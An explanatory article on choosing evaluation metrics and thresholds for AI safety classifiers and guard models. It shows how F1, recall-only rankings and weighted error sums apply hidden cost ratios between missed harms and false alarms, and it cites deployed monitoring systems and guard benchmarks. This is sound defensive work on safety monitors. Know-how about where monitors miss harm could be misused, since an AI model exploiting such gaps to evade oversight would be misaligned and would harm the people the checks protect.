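# Choosing evaluation metrics for safety classifiers when missed harms and false alarms differ in cost

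## What a safety classifier does and how its errors are counted

A safety classifier is a model that scores content or user accounts for harm. Companies that run chatbots, image generators and social networks use these models because nobody could read everything that passes through their services. The operator picks a threshold, and any case whose score reaches it is flagged. The flag then triggers an action, which can range from a log entry to a report to the police.

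A safety classifier misses some harmful cases and flags some benign ones. The costs of these two errors usually differ, often by a lot. People may die if a chatbot helps somebody make a nerve agent, while a chemistry student whose homework question is wrongly flagged may lose a minute. To compare classifiers or set a threshold, an operator needs metrics that reflect those costs, but several of the most popular metrics have a built-in cost ratio that nobody chose.

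### From a score to a flag

A guard model is a classifier built to screen a language model's inputs and outputs. The screening can cover more than the user's latest message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for users of the Claude chatbot, classifiers check every request to two of the company's models, along with stored memory, files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can cause a flag. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, matches uploaded files against digital fingerprints of known child abuse material and uses a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to find material that has no fingerprint yet.

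*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to produce the score. The classifier is a probe, a small model that takes the numbers Google's Gemini model computes internally while processing a prompt and turns them into a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system can run a safeguard instead of continuing with the answer.

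Developers have to choose the threshold, since the score itself does not determine it. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates on validation data, with the heaviest weight on false alarms from ordinary traffic. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which describes a fast guard for prompts, uses a threshold of 0.25, also based on validation results. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

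Many deployed systems chain classifiers. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper threshold, and has a language model decide the cases in between, about 8% of the total in one configuration. In the system built by Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage sends roughly a tenth of traffic to a stronger second stage. The first stage can flag that much traffic because its flags only trigger a second check and don't cause refusals on their own.

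### What a flag sets off

The lightest intervention is to log the flag or watch the account more closely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, lists additional monitoring among the measures for accounts that cross a risk threshold. Human review costs more. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who read flagged activity in context and may dismiss it, escalate it or find a violation.

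A flag can also change the answer the user gets. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, one of the company's strongest models, the less capable Opus 5 answers it instead. Other flags end in refusal. If a request to Opus 5 is flagged for trying to extract the model's internal reasoning, no other model answers it.

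Heavier interventions affect the person or company behind the message. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, limits on sharing and the loss of an account. If an organisation building products on GPT-5 repeatedly makes high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email, then cuts off access if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. A ban for violence may extend to the user's other accounts. OpenAI notifies the police if a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people, and it may notify a teenager's parents in rare cases of apparent acute distress. Users can appeal these decisions, which limits the harm of a wrongful ban, though they may still spend days without an account.

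These steps often happen in sequence. If a person reads every flagged conversation before any ban, a false alarm from the classifier leads to an unnecessary review, and the user is wrongly banned only if the reviewer also makes a mistake. If the ban is automatic, every false alarm leads to a wrongful ban.

### The four outcomes

To count errors, an evaluator needs a label for each case, and the label comes from a policy. In a July 2026 post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. "Dual use" requests could benefit both attackers and defenders. The company wants its classifiers to block everything in the two riskiest categories and allow benign work such as debugging. It expects to allow many low-risk dual-use requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but deliberately blocks a large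 fraction of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as a safety margin, which blocks more benign requests and misses fewer harmful ones as it widens. If two evaluators score the same flags, the one who labels low-risk dual use as harmful will count fewer false alarms than the one who labels it benign.

Once the labels are settled, each case has one of four outcomes. A harmful case is either a harm caught (a true positive) or a missed harm (a false negative). A benign case either passes (a true negative) or becomes a false alarm (a false positive).

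Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier flags 90% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the benign ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 harms caught | 100 missed harms | 1,000 |
| Benign | 9,990 false alarms | 989,010 benign cases passed | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The numbers are invented but plausible. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia compared 28 systems from 17 providers and found that the best at content moderation detected about 95% of harmful material while flagging 2% or less of harmless material. As for rarity, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 0.07% of the model's output in ordinary use would break the company's rules on sexual content, close to one in a thousand. For harassment, the forecast was 8.6 conversation turns in 100,000.

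### The basic metrics

All the usual metrics for a single threshold come out of those four counts.

| Metric | Definition | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (prevalence) | harmful cases ÷ all cases | 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1% |
| Recall (sensitivity, true-positive rate) | harms caught ÷ all harmful cases | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% |
| False-alarm rate (false-positive rate) | false alarms ÷ all benign cases | 9,990 ÷ 999,000 = 1% |
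| Precision (positive predictive value) | harms caught ÷ all flagged cases | 900 ÷ 10,890 = 8.3% |
| Accuracy | (harms caught + benign cases passed) ÷ all cases | 989,910 ÷ 1,000,000 = 99.0% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.15 |

Recall means little without the false-alarm rate, since a classifier that flags everything has a recall of 100%. OpenAI reported that the misuse monitor for GPT-5.6 had a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity on a test set of deliberately hard examples. These figures don't measure how many benign users the monitor disturbs. Precision, in turn, doesn't account for missed harms. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, points out that a guard can reach high precision by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content.

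Precision also changes with the base rate, even when the classifier stays the same. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports all four counts for Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta, on a test set of 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts. The model caught 4,241 harmful prompts, missed 1,520 and raised 29 false alarms. Its recall of 73.6% and false-alarm rate of 4.8% are both worse than in the running example. Yet its precision is 99.3%, compared with 8.3% in that example, because about nine in ten of the test prompts were harmful.

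Accuracy fails in a different way, because a classifier that never flags anything would label 99.9% of the million conversations correctly and so score higher than the classifier that catches 900 harms. The term also covers more than one measure. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) introduces two guard models that label content under whatever policy the operator supplies. It counts an answer as accurate only if it matches the correct label under every policy at once. The larger model scored 46.3% on that measure, which is not comparable to the 99.0% above.

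F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is the main metric reported in much of the guard-model literature. It equals twice the harms caught, divided by the sum of twice the harms caught, the false alarms and the missed harms, which here is 1,800 ÷ 11,890. The formula leaves out the 989,010 benign conversations that passed. Two guards with nearly equal F1 can flag benign conversations at quite different rates. *Exstill* (2026) reports a guard that came within one F1 point of the strongest competitor, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, on each of four groups of test items. On a separate set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, its guard flagged 9.8%, less than half the competitor's rate.

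Operators also track the flag rate, the share of all cases flagged, because they can measure it on live traffic without labelling anything. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reported that under 5% of sessions triggered the model's safeguards. When harm is rare, the flag rate nearly equals the false-alarm rate (1.09% against 1% in the running example), so it is a reasonable measure of the burden on benign users, but it does not measure missed harms. When Anthropic later cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, it had to check separately that the new classifier still flagged harmful requests.

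### Performance across thresholds

A classifier's operating point is its recall and false-alarm rate at a given threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more inputs, so each rate rises or stays the same. A test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gives two such points, although it measured each model together with its safeguards. The safeguarded version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and 1% of the benign ones. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the former and 4.7% of the latter. These rates alone are not enough to decide which system is preferable.

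A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) traces part of this curve for an off-the-shelf guard and for fine-tuned versions of it. Across six settings, the original guard's recall rose from zero to 68% as its false-alarm rate went up, while a fine-tuned version's went from 47% to 98%. The original guard needed a false-alarm rate of 5 to 10% to reach the recall that the fine-tuned versions had at 1%. The relative costs of missed harms and false alarms hardly matter in this comparison, because the fine-tuned guard catches more harm for the same number of false alarms.

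The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is a single number equal to the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best classifier in *Reflex-Guard* reached 0.990 on test data that resembled its training data. In the running example, the area under straight lines joining the operating point to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot is 0.945. A curve with the usual outward-bowed shape would therefore have at least that AUROC, even though eleven in twelve flags are false alarms. Much of the area comes from thresholds that no operator would use, such as one with a 50% false-alarm rate, at which the service would flag 499,500 benign conversations.

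AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score would leave it unchanged. Calibration depends on the values themselves. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often cases are harmful, so a fifth of the cases it scores 0.2 are harmful. If the classifier in the running example is calibrated, its scores over the million conversations add up to about 1,000, and the scores of the 10,890 flagged conversations average 0.083, the same as the precision. Calibration matters when an operator derives a threshold from costs, because the derivation treats the score as a probability.

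### Two exchange rates

None of these metrics includes an explicit judgement about how bad a missed harm is compared with a false alarm. An operator can express that judgement as an exchange rate, *k*, which is the number of false alarms it would accept to catch one more harmful case. The value of *k* depends on the intervention, since a needless review takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and some of the user's privacy, while a wrongful suspension takes away an account that somebody may need for work.

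For the running example, assume that catching one harmful conversation is worth *k* false alarms, where *k* is 100 if a flag leads to a review and 5 if it automatically suspends the user. Assume also that each conversation comes from a different user. Both values of *k* are illustrative, and a real operator would have to justify its own. The classifier raises 9,990 false alarms to catch 900 harmful conversations, or about eleven for each one caught. Is that good enough for sending conversations to review, or for suspending users automatically?

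## What the F1 score assumes about missed harms and false alarms

The classifier in the running example has an F1 of 0.15 whether a flag leads to a review or to a suspension. Nothing in the formula depends on the intervention:

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

TP stands for harms caught, FP for false alarms and FN for missed harms. Each error of either kind adds one to the denominator.

The F1 score comes from document search, where it makes sense to ignore true negatives because somebody searching an archive wants the relevant documents and doesn't care how many irrelevant ones the system left out. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces the measure to C. J. van Rijsbergen's 1979 textbook on information retrieval. Researchers later used it in text classification, computer vision and medicine, and many of their papers give no reason for using it beyond custom.

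F1 implies a relative cost for missed harms and false alarms, but the ratio is almost never one to one. Because the two errors enter the formula in the same way, people often say that F1 treats them as equally costly. *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) makes this claim, although its experiments contain two counterexamples.

### The exchange rate inside F1

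An operator who lowers a threshold catches more harm and raises more false alarms. Suppose that catching one more harmful case brings *x* extra false alarms. The caught case moves from FN to TP, which adds 2 to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. The false alarms add *x* to the denominator. F1 therefore rises only if 2 ÷ (1 + *x*) is greater than the current F1, which means that *x* must be smaller than

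(2 − F1) ÷ F1

Anyone who maximises F1 adopts this exchange rate, *k*. It is 1.5 when F1 is 0.8, 9 when F1 is 0.2, and about 12 at the operating point of the running example. The rate is 1, meaning equal costs, only when F1 is 1, and a classifier with that score makes no errors.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if the scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 the classifier can attain. A classifier whose best F1 is 0.8 should then flag everything that scores 0.4 or more. Cases at that threshold are harmful 40% of the time, so flagging them brings 1.5 false alarms per harm caught, which matches the formula above. Lipton and colleagues contrast this with ordinary cost-based rules, where the threshold depends on the costs of the two errors and not on the classifier's overall performance.

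The implied exchange rate depends on the classifier's performance, so replacing a weak classifier with a better one raises the best attainable F1 and lowers the rate, even though each missed harm and each false alarm is as bad as before. In the running example, maximising F1 would give the right rate for suspensions (*k* = 5) only if the best attainable F1 were one third, and for reviews (*k* = 100) only if it were about 0.02. The implied rate also can't fall below 1, so F1 is unsuitable for any intervention whose false alarms are worse than missed harms, which might include reporting users to the police for minor offences.

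When a classifier is set to maximise F1, whether it flags a case can depend on the other cases in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a 10% chance of being positive. If it has the highest score in its batch, the classifier flags it. If it is in a large batch where every other case has a 50% chance, the best F1 is about two thirds and the threshold is one third, so the classifier doesn't flag it.

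At the extreme, a classifier that gives every case the same score cannot distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones, yet it maximises its expected F1 by flagging everything. Its F1 is then 2*b* ÷ (1 + *b*), where *b* is the base rate, and the implied exchange rate is 1 ÷ *b*. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, this means accepting up to 1,000 false alarms per harm caught.

Lipton and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they tagged biomedical articles with terms from a list of 26,853. They chose a threshold for each term to maximise the average F1 over all terms. "Humans", which the classifier predicted well, got a threshold of 0.458. "Platypus", which it could hardly predict, got 0.000234, and the system attached that and several other rare terms to more than a third of the test documents. At these thresholds, one miss counts as much as about 1.2 false alarms for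 "Humans" and 4,300 for "Platypus". A guard model that scores many categories of harm separately could go wrong in the same way if its developers tuned the thresholds for average F1, and the rare categories it recognises worst would produce the most false alarms.

Developers usually find the best threshold by trying many on labelled data. This is unreliable when harms are rare, because a harmful case that ranks first by luck can make a very high threshold look best. Lipton and colleagues calculate that, for an uninformative classifier, the problem persists until the sample exceeds (1 − *b*) ÷ *b*² cases, or about a million labelled conversations at the running example's base rate.

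Marwah and colleagues trained a classifier on each of five real data sets, including network intrusions, phishing sites and card fraud, and compared the threshold that maximised F1 with the one that minimised the cost of errors. When both kinds of error had equal costs, the two thresholds gave the same total cost on three data sets. On the other two, the cost-based threshold gave a total cost 10.6% and 17.2% lower. The precision and recall they report explain why. On the first three data sets the best F1 was about 0.95 or higher, which implies an exchange rate between 1.0 and 1.1. On the other two it was 0.80 and 0.58, which implies rates of 1.5 and 2.4.

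### Weights that differ between classifiers

In *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, Hand and Christen (2018) made a related criticism while studying record linkage, the task of finding entries in different databases that refer to the same person or thing. They showed that F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is also an ordinary weighted average of the two. The weight on recall is the number of actual matches divided by the sum of actual matches and predicted matches.

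F1's weight on recall is harmful cases ÷ (harmful cases + flags). The running example has 1,000 harmful conversations and 10,890 flags, so recall gets a weight of 8% and precision gets 92%. If a classifier flagged only 1,000 conversations, F1 would weight recall and precision equally. Hand and Christen call this dependence on the classifier a major conceptual weakness, since the relative importance of precision and recall should come from the problem and the user. In their view, an F1 comparison is fair only if every method flags the same number of cases.

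The exchange rate from the previous section shifts from one classifier to another, however the F1 formula is written. For an operator, who has to trade actual missed harms against actual false alarms, this is a stronger objection to F1 than the shifting weights. A defender of F1 could reply that the formula is the same for everybody and that the shifting weights appear only when somebody rewrites a harmonic mean as an arithmetic one. That reply seems right, but it applies only to the weights.

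Some researchers have switched to a variant called F-star, which is TP ÷ (TP + FP + FN). *Privacy-preserving Deep Learning based Record Linkage* (2022) reports it alongside F1. F-star is easier to interpret, but it always ranks classifiers in the same order as F1 and leads to the same threshold, so using it doesn't change the exchange rate between missed harms and false alarms.

### The effect of the test mix

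F1 also changes with the share of harmful cases in the test set. The table shows F1 at different shares, with the running example's recall fixed at 90% and its false-alarm rate at 1%.

| Share of cases that are harmful | Precision | F1 | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 0.94 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 90.9% | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 47.6% | 0.62 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.15 | 12.2 |

A developer who tested this classifier on a set where half the examples are harmful could accurately report an F1 of 0.94, but the operator would see an F1 of 0.15 on live traffic. Most public test sets have a share of harmful examples close to that in the top row. In *TRACE*, 57% of the prompts are unsafe.

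Classifiers with similar F1 scores on a balanced test set can also perform very differently when harms are rare. PolyGuard-8B had the best F1 for prompts in *TRACE*, at 0.91. It missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.1% of safe ones. The classifier in the running example would score 0.94 on that test, only slightly higher. If both kept their error rates at a base rate of 0.1%, PolyGuard-8B's F1 would fall to 0.02 and the other classifier's to 0.15. PolyGuard-8B would raise about 100 false alarms per harm caught, compared with 11 for the other classifier.

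### Repairs: F-beta and the C-score

Van Rijsbergen's original measure already had a dial for the relative importance of recall and precision. In its modern form it is called F-beta:

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP ÷ ((1 + β²)TP + FP + β²FN)

F1 is the F-beta score with β set to 1. The F2 formula gives a missed harm four times the weight of a false alarm, although β is usually described as how many times more important recall is than precision, which suggests a weight of two. The implied exchange rate depends on the score. By the same reasoning as for F1, it is (1 + β²) ÷ F-beta − 1, which for F2 is 5.25 when the score is 0.8 and 24 when it is 0.2.

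A higher β lowers the threshold, so F2 is a reasonable choice for someone who only wants to give recall more weight. But an operator can't use β to fix the exchange rate at 100. The right β would depend on the best attainable score, which itself depends on β, and the right value would change with every new classifier or test set.

The C-score, which Marwah and colleagues propose as a replacement for F1, takes the cost ratio as an input. They define it as

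C-score = (1 ÷ precision − 1) × recall + *r* × (1 − recall)

where *r* is the cost of a missed harm divided by the cost of a false alarm. Written in counts, this is (FP + *r* × FN) ÷ (TP + FN), or the total cost of errors per harmful case, measured in false alarms. Lower is better. If correct decisions cost nothing, *r* is the same as *k*.

In the running example, the C-score (lower is better) is 10.5 for automatic suspension, where *k* is 5, and 20.0 for review, where *k* is 100. A classifier that never flags anything scores *k*. Using the example classifier is therefore worse than doing nothing for suspension (10.5 against 5) but much better for review (20.0 against 100). F1 is 0.15 in both cases.

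Marwah and colleagues tested cost ratios of 0.1 and 10 on their five data sets. Thresholds based on the C-score cut the cost of errors by an average of 49% compared with thresholds based on F1, with savings ranging from 10% to 86%. Some saving was expected because the C-score thresholds were chosen to minimise cost, and the ratios were only illustrations. Still, savings this large suggest that choosing a threshold by F1 can substantially increase the cost of errors when either type of error costs ten times as much as the other.

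Like F1, the C-score depends on precision, which has to be measured on data with the right base rate. If an evaluator measured the running example on a test set that was half harmful, with *k* = 5, the C-score would be 0.51, about a tenth of the score for doing nothing. That low score would make automatic suspension look better than it is. Marwah and colleagues note that the validation data for a production system should match the true distribution. They also give a version based on recall, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is safer because the evaluator has to state the base rate.

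### Recall as the main metric

Another response is to stop balancing the two errors and rank classifiers by recall. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ranked 14 guard models this way on 79,331 text samples, of which 54.7% were unsafe. They justify this by arguing that missing harmful content is a greater risk than flagging safe content.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-alarm rate (calculated) |
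|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard (4B) | 84.0% | 68.8% | 0.76 | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety (8B) | 77.3% | 74.9% | 0.76 | 31% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard (20B) | 24.9% | 80.7% | 0.38 | 7% |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 54.7% | 0.71 | 100% |

The last column is derived from the reported recall and precision, and the last row was added for comparison. The winning model flagged nearly half of the safe samples. A classifier that flagged every sample would have won the recall ranking outright and beaten eight of the 14 models on F1.

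Harsh and colleagues are surely right that a guard with 25% recall is little use where missed harms are serious. But "greater risk" could mean that a missed harm is twice as bad as a false alarm or ten thousand times as bad, and the choice of model depends on that ratio. Ranking models by recall alone treats a missed harm as infinitely worse than a false alarm.

Qwen Guard can output "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. This raised its recall from 46.8% to 84.0% and moved it from tenth place to first. They judged the loss of precision, from 89.1% to 68.8%, to be worth it. On their test set, the change added slightly less than one false alarm per extra harm caught. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same change in error rates would add about 1,050 false alarms per extra harm caught, ten times what we would accept even for review in the running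 example. The figure for ordinary traffic may well be lower, because all the safe samples came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text that contains a lot of borderline material.

Harsh and colleagues also tested how sensitive F1 is to the labels. RealToxicityPrompts gives each text a toxicity score, and they varied the cut-off above which a text counted as unsafe. At a cut-off of 0.3, 90.6% of all samples were unsafe and Qwen Guard had the highest F1 of the 14 models, at 0.82. At 0.7, about a quarter were unsafe and Qwen Guard fell to tenth place with 0.49, even though its recall had risen from 71% to 92%. Both the share of unsafe samples and the meaning of "unsafe" changed, so the drop can't be attributed to the base rate alone. Harsh and colleagues defend their default cut-off of 0.5 partly by saying that F1 peaks there, but for each of their top five models it was higher at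 0.4. Even if F1 did peak at 0.5, that would not justify drawing the line between harmful and harmless there.

### Models that over-flag and models that under-flag

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) examined whether models erred more toward missed harms or false alarms. The study combined seven public benchmarks into one test of about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and asked six general-purpose language models to flag each item or let it pass. It also tested four dedicated guard models and three reference models.

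Two of the general models failed in opposite ways. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of benign items and missed 54% of harmful ones.

Whether OLMo or Llama scores higher depends on the version of F1. Hu reports macro-F1, which averages the F1 for finding harmful items with the F1 for finding benign ones. On this measure, OLMo scores 0.64 and Llama 0.44. The ordinary F1 for harmful items, calculated from the average error rates, puts Llama ahead, at about 0.67 to OLMo's 0.59. A model that flagged everything on a balanced test would also score about 0.67.

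Hu then calculated which model would have the lowest error cost at base rates from 1% to 50%, with a missed harm costing one, five or ten times as much as a false alarm. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest of the six, had the lowest cost in most combinations. OLMo had the lowest in five, mainly where harm was rare, but flagging nothing would have cost even less in all five. At a base rate of 1% and a cost ratio of ten, OLMo's errors cost the equivalent of 0.15 false alarms per item, compared with 0.10 for flagging nothing.

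The dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms than the general models, 4% to 19% compared with an average of 33%. But two of them missed many harmful items, 34.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 50.2% for ShieldGemma 9B. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so some of its misses come from a mismatch between its policy and the test.

These error profiles don't always carry over to other tests. In *TRACE*, the ShieldGemma models had the opposite problem, flagging far too much safe content. Small changes to the prompt can also change the error rates. The models Hu tested answered (A) to flag an item or (B) to let it pass. When Hu swapped the two letters, OLMo went from missing 80% of the harmful items in one benchmark to missing 2%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. An operator therefore needs to measure both error rates with its own prompt and policy, since the more common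 type of error may differ from the one in published results.

### When F1 is good enough

F1 is still the usual headline metric. *TRACE* calls it "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness", and Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, summarise their guardrail system for AI agents with an average gain of 22% in F1. This is reasonable because a ranking needs a single number, and F1 is a better one than accuracy when harm is rare. Like the C-score, F1 leaves out benign conversations that are correctly allowed through, which is right on cost grounds if allowing them has no cost.

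F1 also appeals to people because they don't have to state a cost ratio, but it still applies one, which depends on the classifier's performance and the test mix. Hand and Christen concede that people find stating a ratio very difficult, including doctors choosing thresholds for a diagnosis and financial firms whose costs are already in money. Even so, an operator who can't say whether *k* should be 50 or 200 knows enough to choose a better ratio than the one F1 applies. For the review queue in the running example, either figure is more defensible than the 12 that F1 implies.

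F1 ranks two classifiers correctly when one makes fewer errors of both kinds on the same test set. It also ranks candidates correctly when they all flag the same number of cases, because the one that finds more harms also raises fewer false alarms. Suppose reviewers can handle 10,890 conversations, and each of two classifiers flags that many. One finds 900 harmful conversations and the other finds 950. The second has 50 fewer missed harms and 50 fewer false alarms, so it is better however the two kinds of error are weighted, and its F1 is higher, at 0.16 instead of 0.15.

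In other cases, F1 should at least be reported with the recall, the false-alarm rate and the share of harmful cases in the test set. A reader can't recover these three figures from an F1 score, but can use them to work out F1, the C-score or the expected number of false alarms at any base rate, provided the error rates hold. Lipton and colleagues similarly say that reporting precision and recall separately is more informative than reporting F1 alone.

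## Setting the threshold from the costs of the two errors

Maximising F1 sets how many false alarms a developer accepts to catch one more harm, without the developer choosing that number. An operator can instead state how many false alarms a caught harm is worth and calculate the threshold from that. Doctors have had this calculation since the 1970s as a way to decide how likely a disease must be before they treat it.

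### Deriving the threshold

Take one conversation, and let *p* be the probability that it is harmful. If it is harmful, acting on it brings a net benefit *B* compared with leaving it alone. If it is benign, acting brings a net cost *C*. The operator should act when the expected benefit is larger than the expected cost:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

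If catching one harmful case is worth *k* false alarms, then *B* is *k* times *C*, and the threshold becomes

1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

For review, where *k* is 100, the threshold is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. Among conversations exactly at this threshold, 100 are benign for each harmful one, so it can make sense to review a conversation that is almost certainly benign. For automatic suspension, where *k* is 5, the threshold is 1 ÷ 6, or about 16.7%. The common default of 50% is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

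Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this rule to medicine in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out a version that starts from the value of four outcomes: treating or not treating a patient who has the disease, and treating or not treating one who doesn't. The net benefit is the difference treatment makes to a patient with the disease, and the net harm is the difference it makes to a patient without it.

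Because *B* is a difference, it is usually smaller than the harm itself. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, quote these values for colorectal cancer: −100 for a missed cancer, −11 for one that doctors find and treat, −1 for a needless procedure and 0 for a healthy person left alone. Finding a cancer is worth 89 rather than 100, because treatment has risks and doesn't always work. The threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 89), or 1.1%. An operator would likewise subtract any harm that a flag fails to prevent, such as harm that a suspended user does from another account.

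Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the same threshold for machine learning from a table of four costs, which can be measured in money, wasted time or the severity of an illness. The decision depends only on the ratio of *B* to *C*.

Elkan also warned against measuring costs from different baselines. The table published with a well-known German loan dataset assigns a cost of 5 to lending to somebody who defaults, 1 to turning away a good customer and 0 to either correct decision. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever applied, so both refusals should have the same cost. Correcting the table leaves the threshold at a one-in-six chance of default but changes the total costs. Elkan compared a bank that had one customer with each of the four outcomes to a bank whose four customers all repaid their loans. The difference in total cost is 8,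 but the published table gives 6. An evaluator who compares total costs between months with different amounts of harmful traffic could make the same mistake.

Pauker and Kassirer later added a second threshold in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), for a doctor who can wait, order a test or treat at once. One threshold separates waiting from testing, and the other separates testing from treating. An operator who can both review and suspend has a similar choice. The 16.7% threshold comes from comparing suspension with doing nothing. If review would catch most of the same harm and do less damage to innocent users, automatic suspension needs a higher probability.

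### The same rule on the ROC curve

An operator can also find the right threshold from recall and false-alarm rates, without reading the scores as probabilities. Let *b* be the base rate. Lowering the threshold slightly raises recall by some amount, which catches *b* times that amount of extra harm per case screened. It also raises the false-alarm rate, which adds (1 − *b*) times that increase in false alarms. The change is worthwhile as long as the extra harm caught, multiplied by *k*, exceeds the extra false alarms. The operator should therefore stop where the slope of the ROC curve has fallen to

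(1 − *b*) ÷ (*b* × *k*)

*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) credits this condition to McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975), who used decision theory to choose cut-offs for diagnostic tests.

In the running example, the slope should be about 10 for review and 200 for suspension. For review, each increase of 0.1 percentage points in the false-alarm rate must raise recall by at least 1 point. For suspension, it must raise recall by at least 20 points, which is possible only at the far left of the curve, where the classifier flags very little.

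The condition also helps an operator choose between the two OpenAI models that SecureBio tested. GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate was higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's by 16.7 percentage points on requests that should be refused and by 3.7 points on benign ones. If one request in a thousand is harmful, switching from Sol to Astra adds about 220 false alarms for each extra harmful request refused. If one in a hundred is harmful, it adds about 22. An operator willing to accept up to 100 should prefer Sol if one request in a thousand is harmful and Astra if one in a hundred is, provided the models' error rates are the same on its own traffic.

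### The exchange rate implied by an existing threshold

Developers often choose a threshold without discussing costs. But as Smits points out, any threshold they choose is optimal for some cost ratio, and that ratio can usually be worked out.

If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of *t* implies that *k* is (1 − *t*) ÷ *t*. The threshold of 0.25 in *Reflex-Guard* would then imply that one caught harm is worth three false alarms.

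If the scores aren't calibrated, an evaluator can compare neighbouring thresholds. Suppose that in the running example, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.9% to 1% lifted recall from 88% to 90%. That step added 999 false alarms and caught 20 more harmful conversations, or about 50 false alarms for each. Suppose a further step to 1.1% would lift recall only to 90.5%, adding about 200 false alarms for each extra harmful conversation caught. An operator who stops at 1% is acting as if *k* were between 50 and 200. That range suits review, but it is at least ten times too high for suspension.

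A single operating point gives only loose bounds on *k*. In the running example, *k* must be at least 11, or the operator would do better to flag nothing. It must also be below about 9,900, or the operator would do better to flag everything.

The implied number of false alarms per extra case found also depends on the base rate. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives an example in which a doctor lowers the threshold for suspected breast cancer from a 5% probability to 2%. The change finds 15 more of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 30 more of every 100 healthy women. This change in error rates produces 38 false alarms per extra cancer found if 5% of the women have cancer, and about 400 if 0.5% do.

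Some popular methods therefore give the two errors very unequal weights when harm is rare. Youden's J, which medical researchers often maximise to choose a cut-off, is recall minus the false-alarm rate. It gives the two rates equal weight, but Smits shows that, contrary to some descriptions, it treats the two errors as equally undesirable only when half the population is ill. At a prevalence of 25%, a missed case counts as much as three false alarms, and at the running example's base rate of 0.1%, it would count as much as 999. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist valuing a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men.

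Any weighted sum of the two error rates has this problem, including the one that Kramár and colleagues minimised for their Gemini probes. At a base rate of 0.1%, if a developer gave the false-alarm rate ten times the weight of the miss rate, each missed harm would still count as much as about 100 false alarms, even though false alarms would appear to matter more.

### Why the scores have to be calibrated

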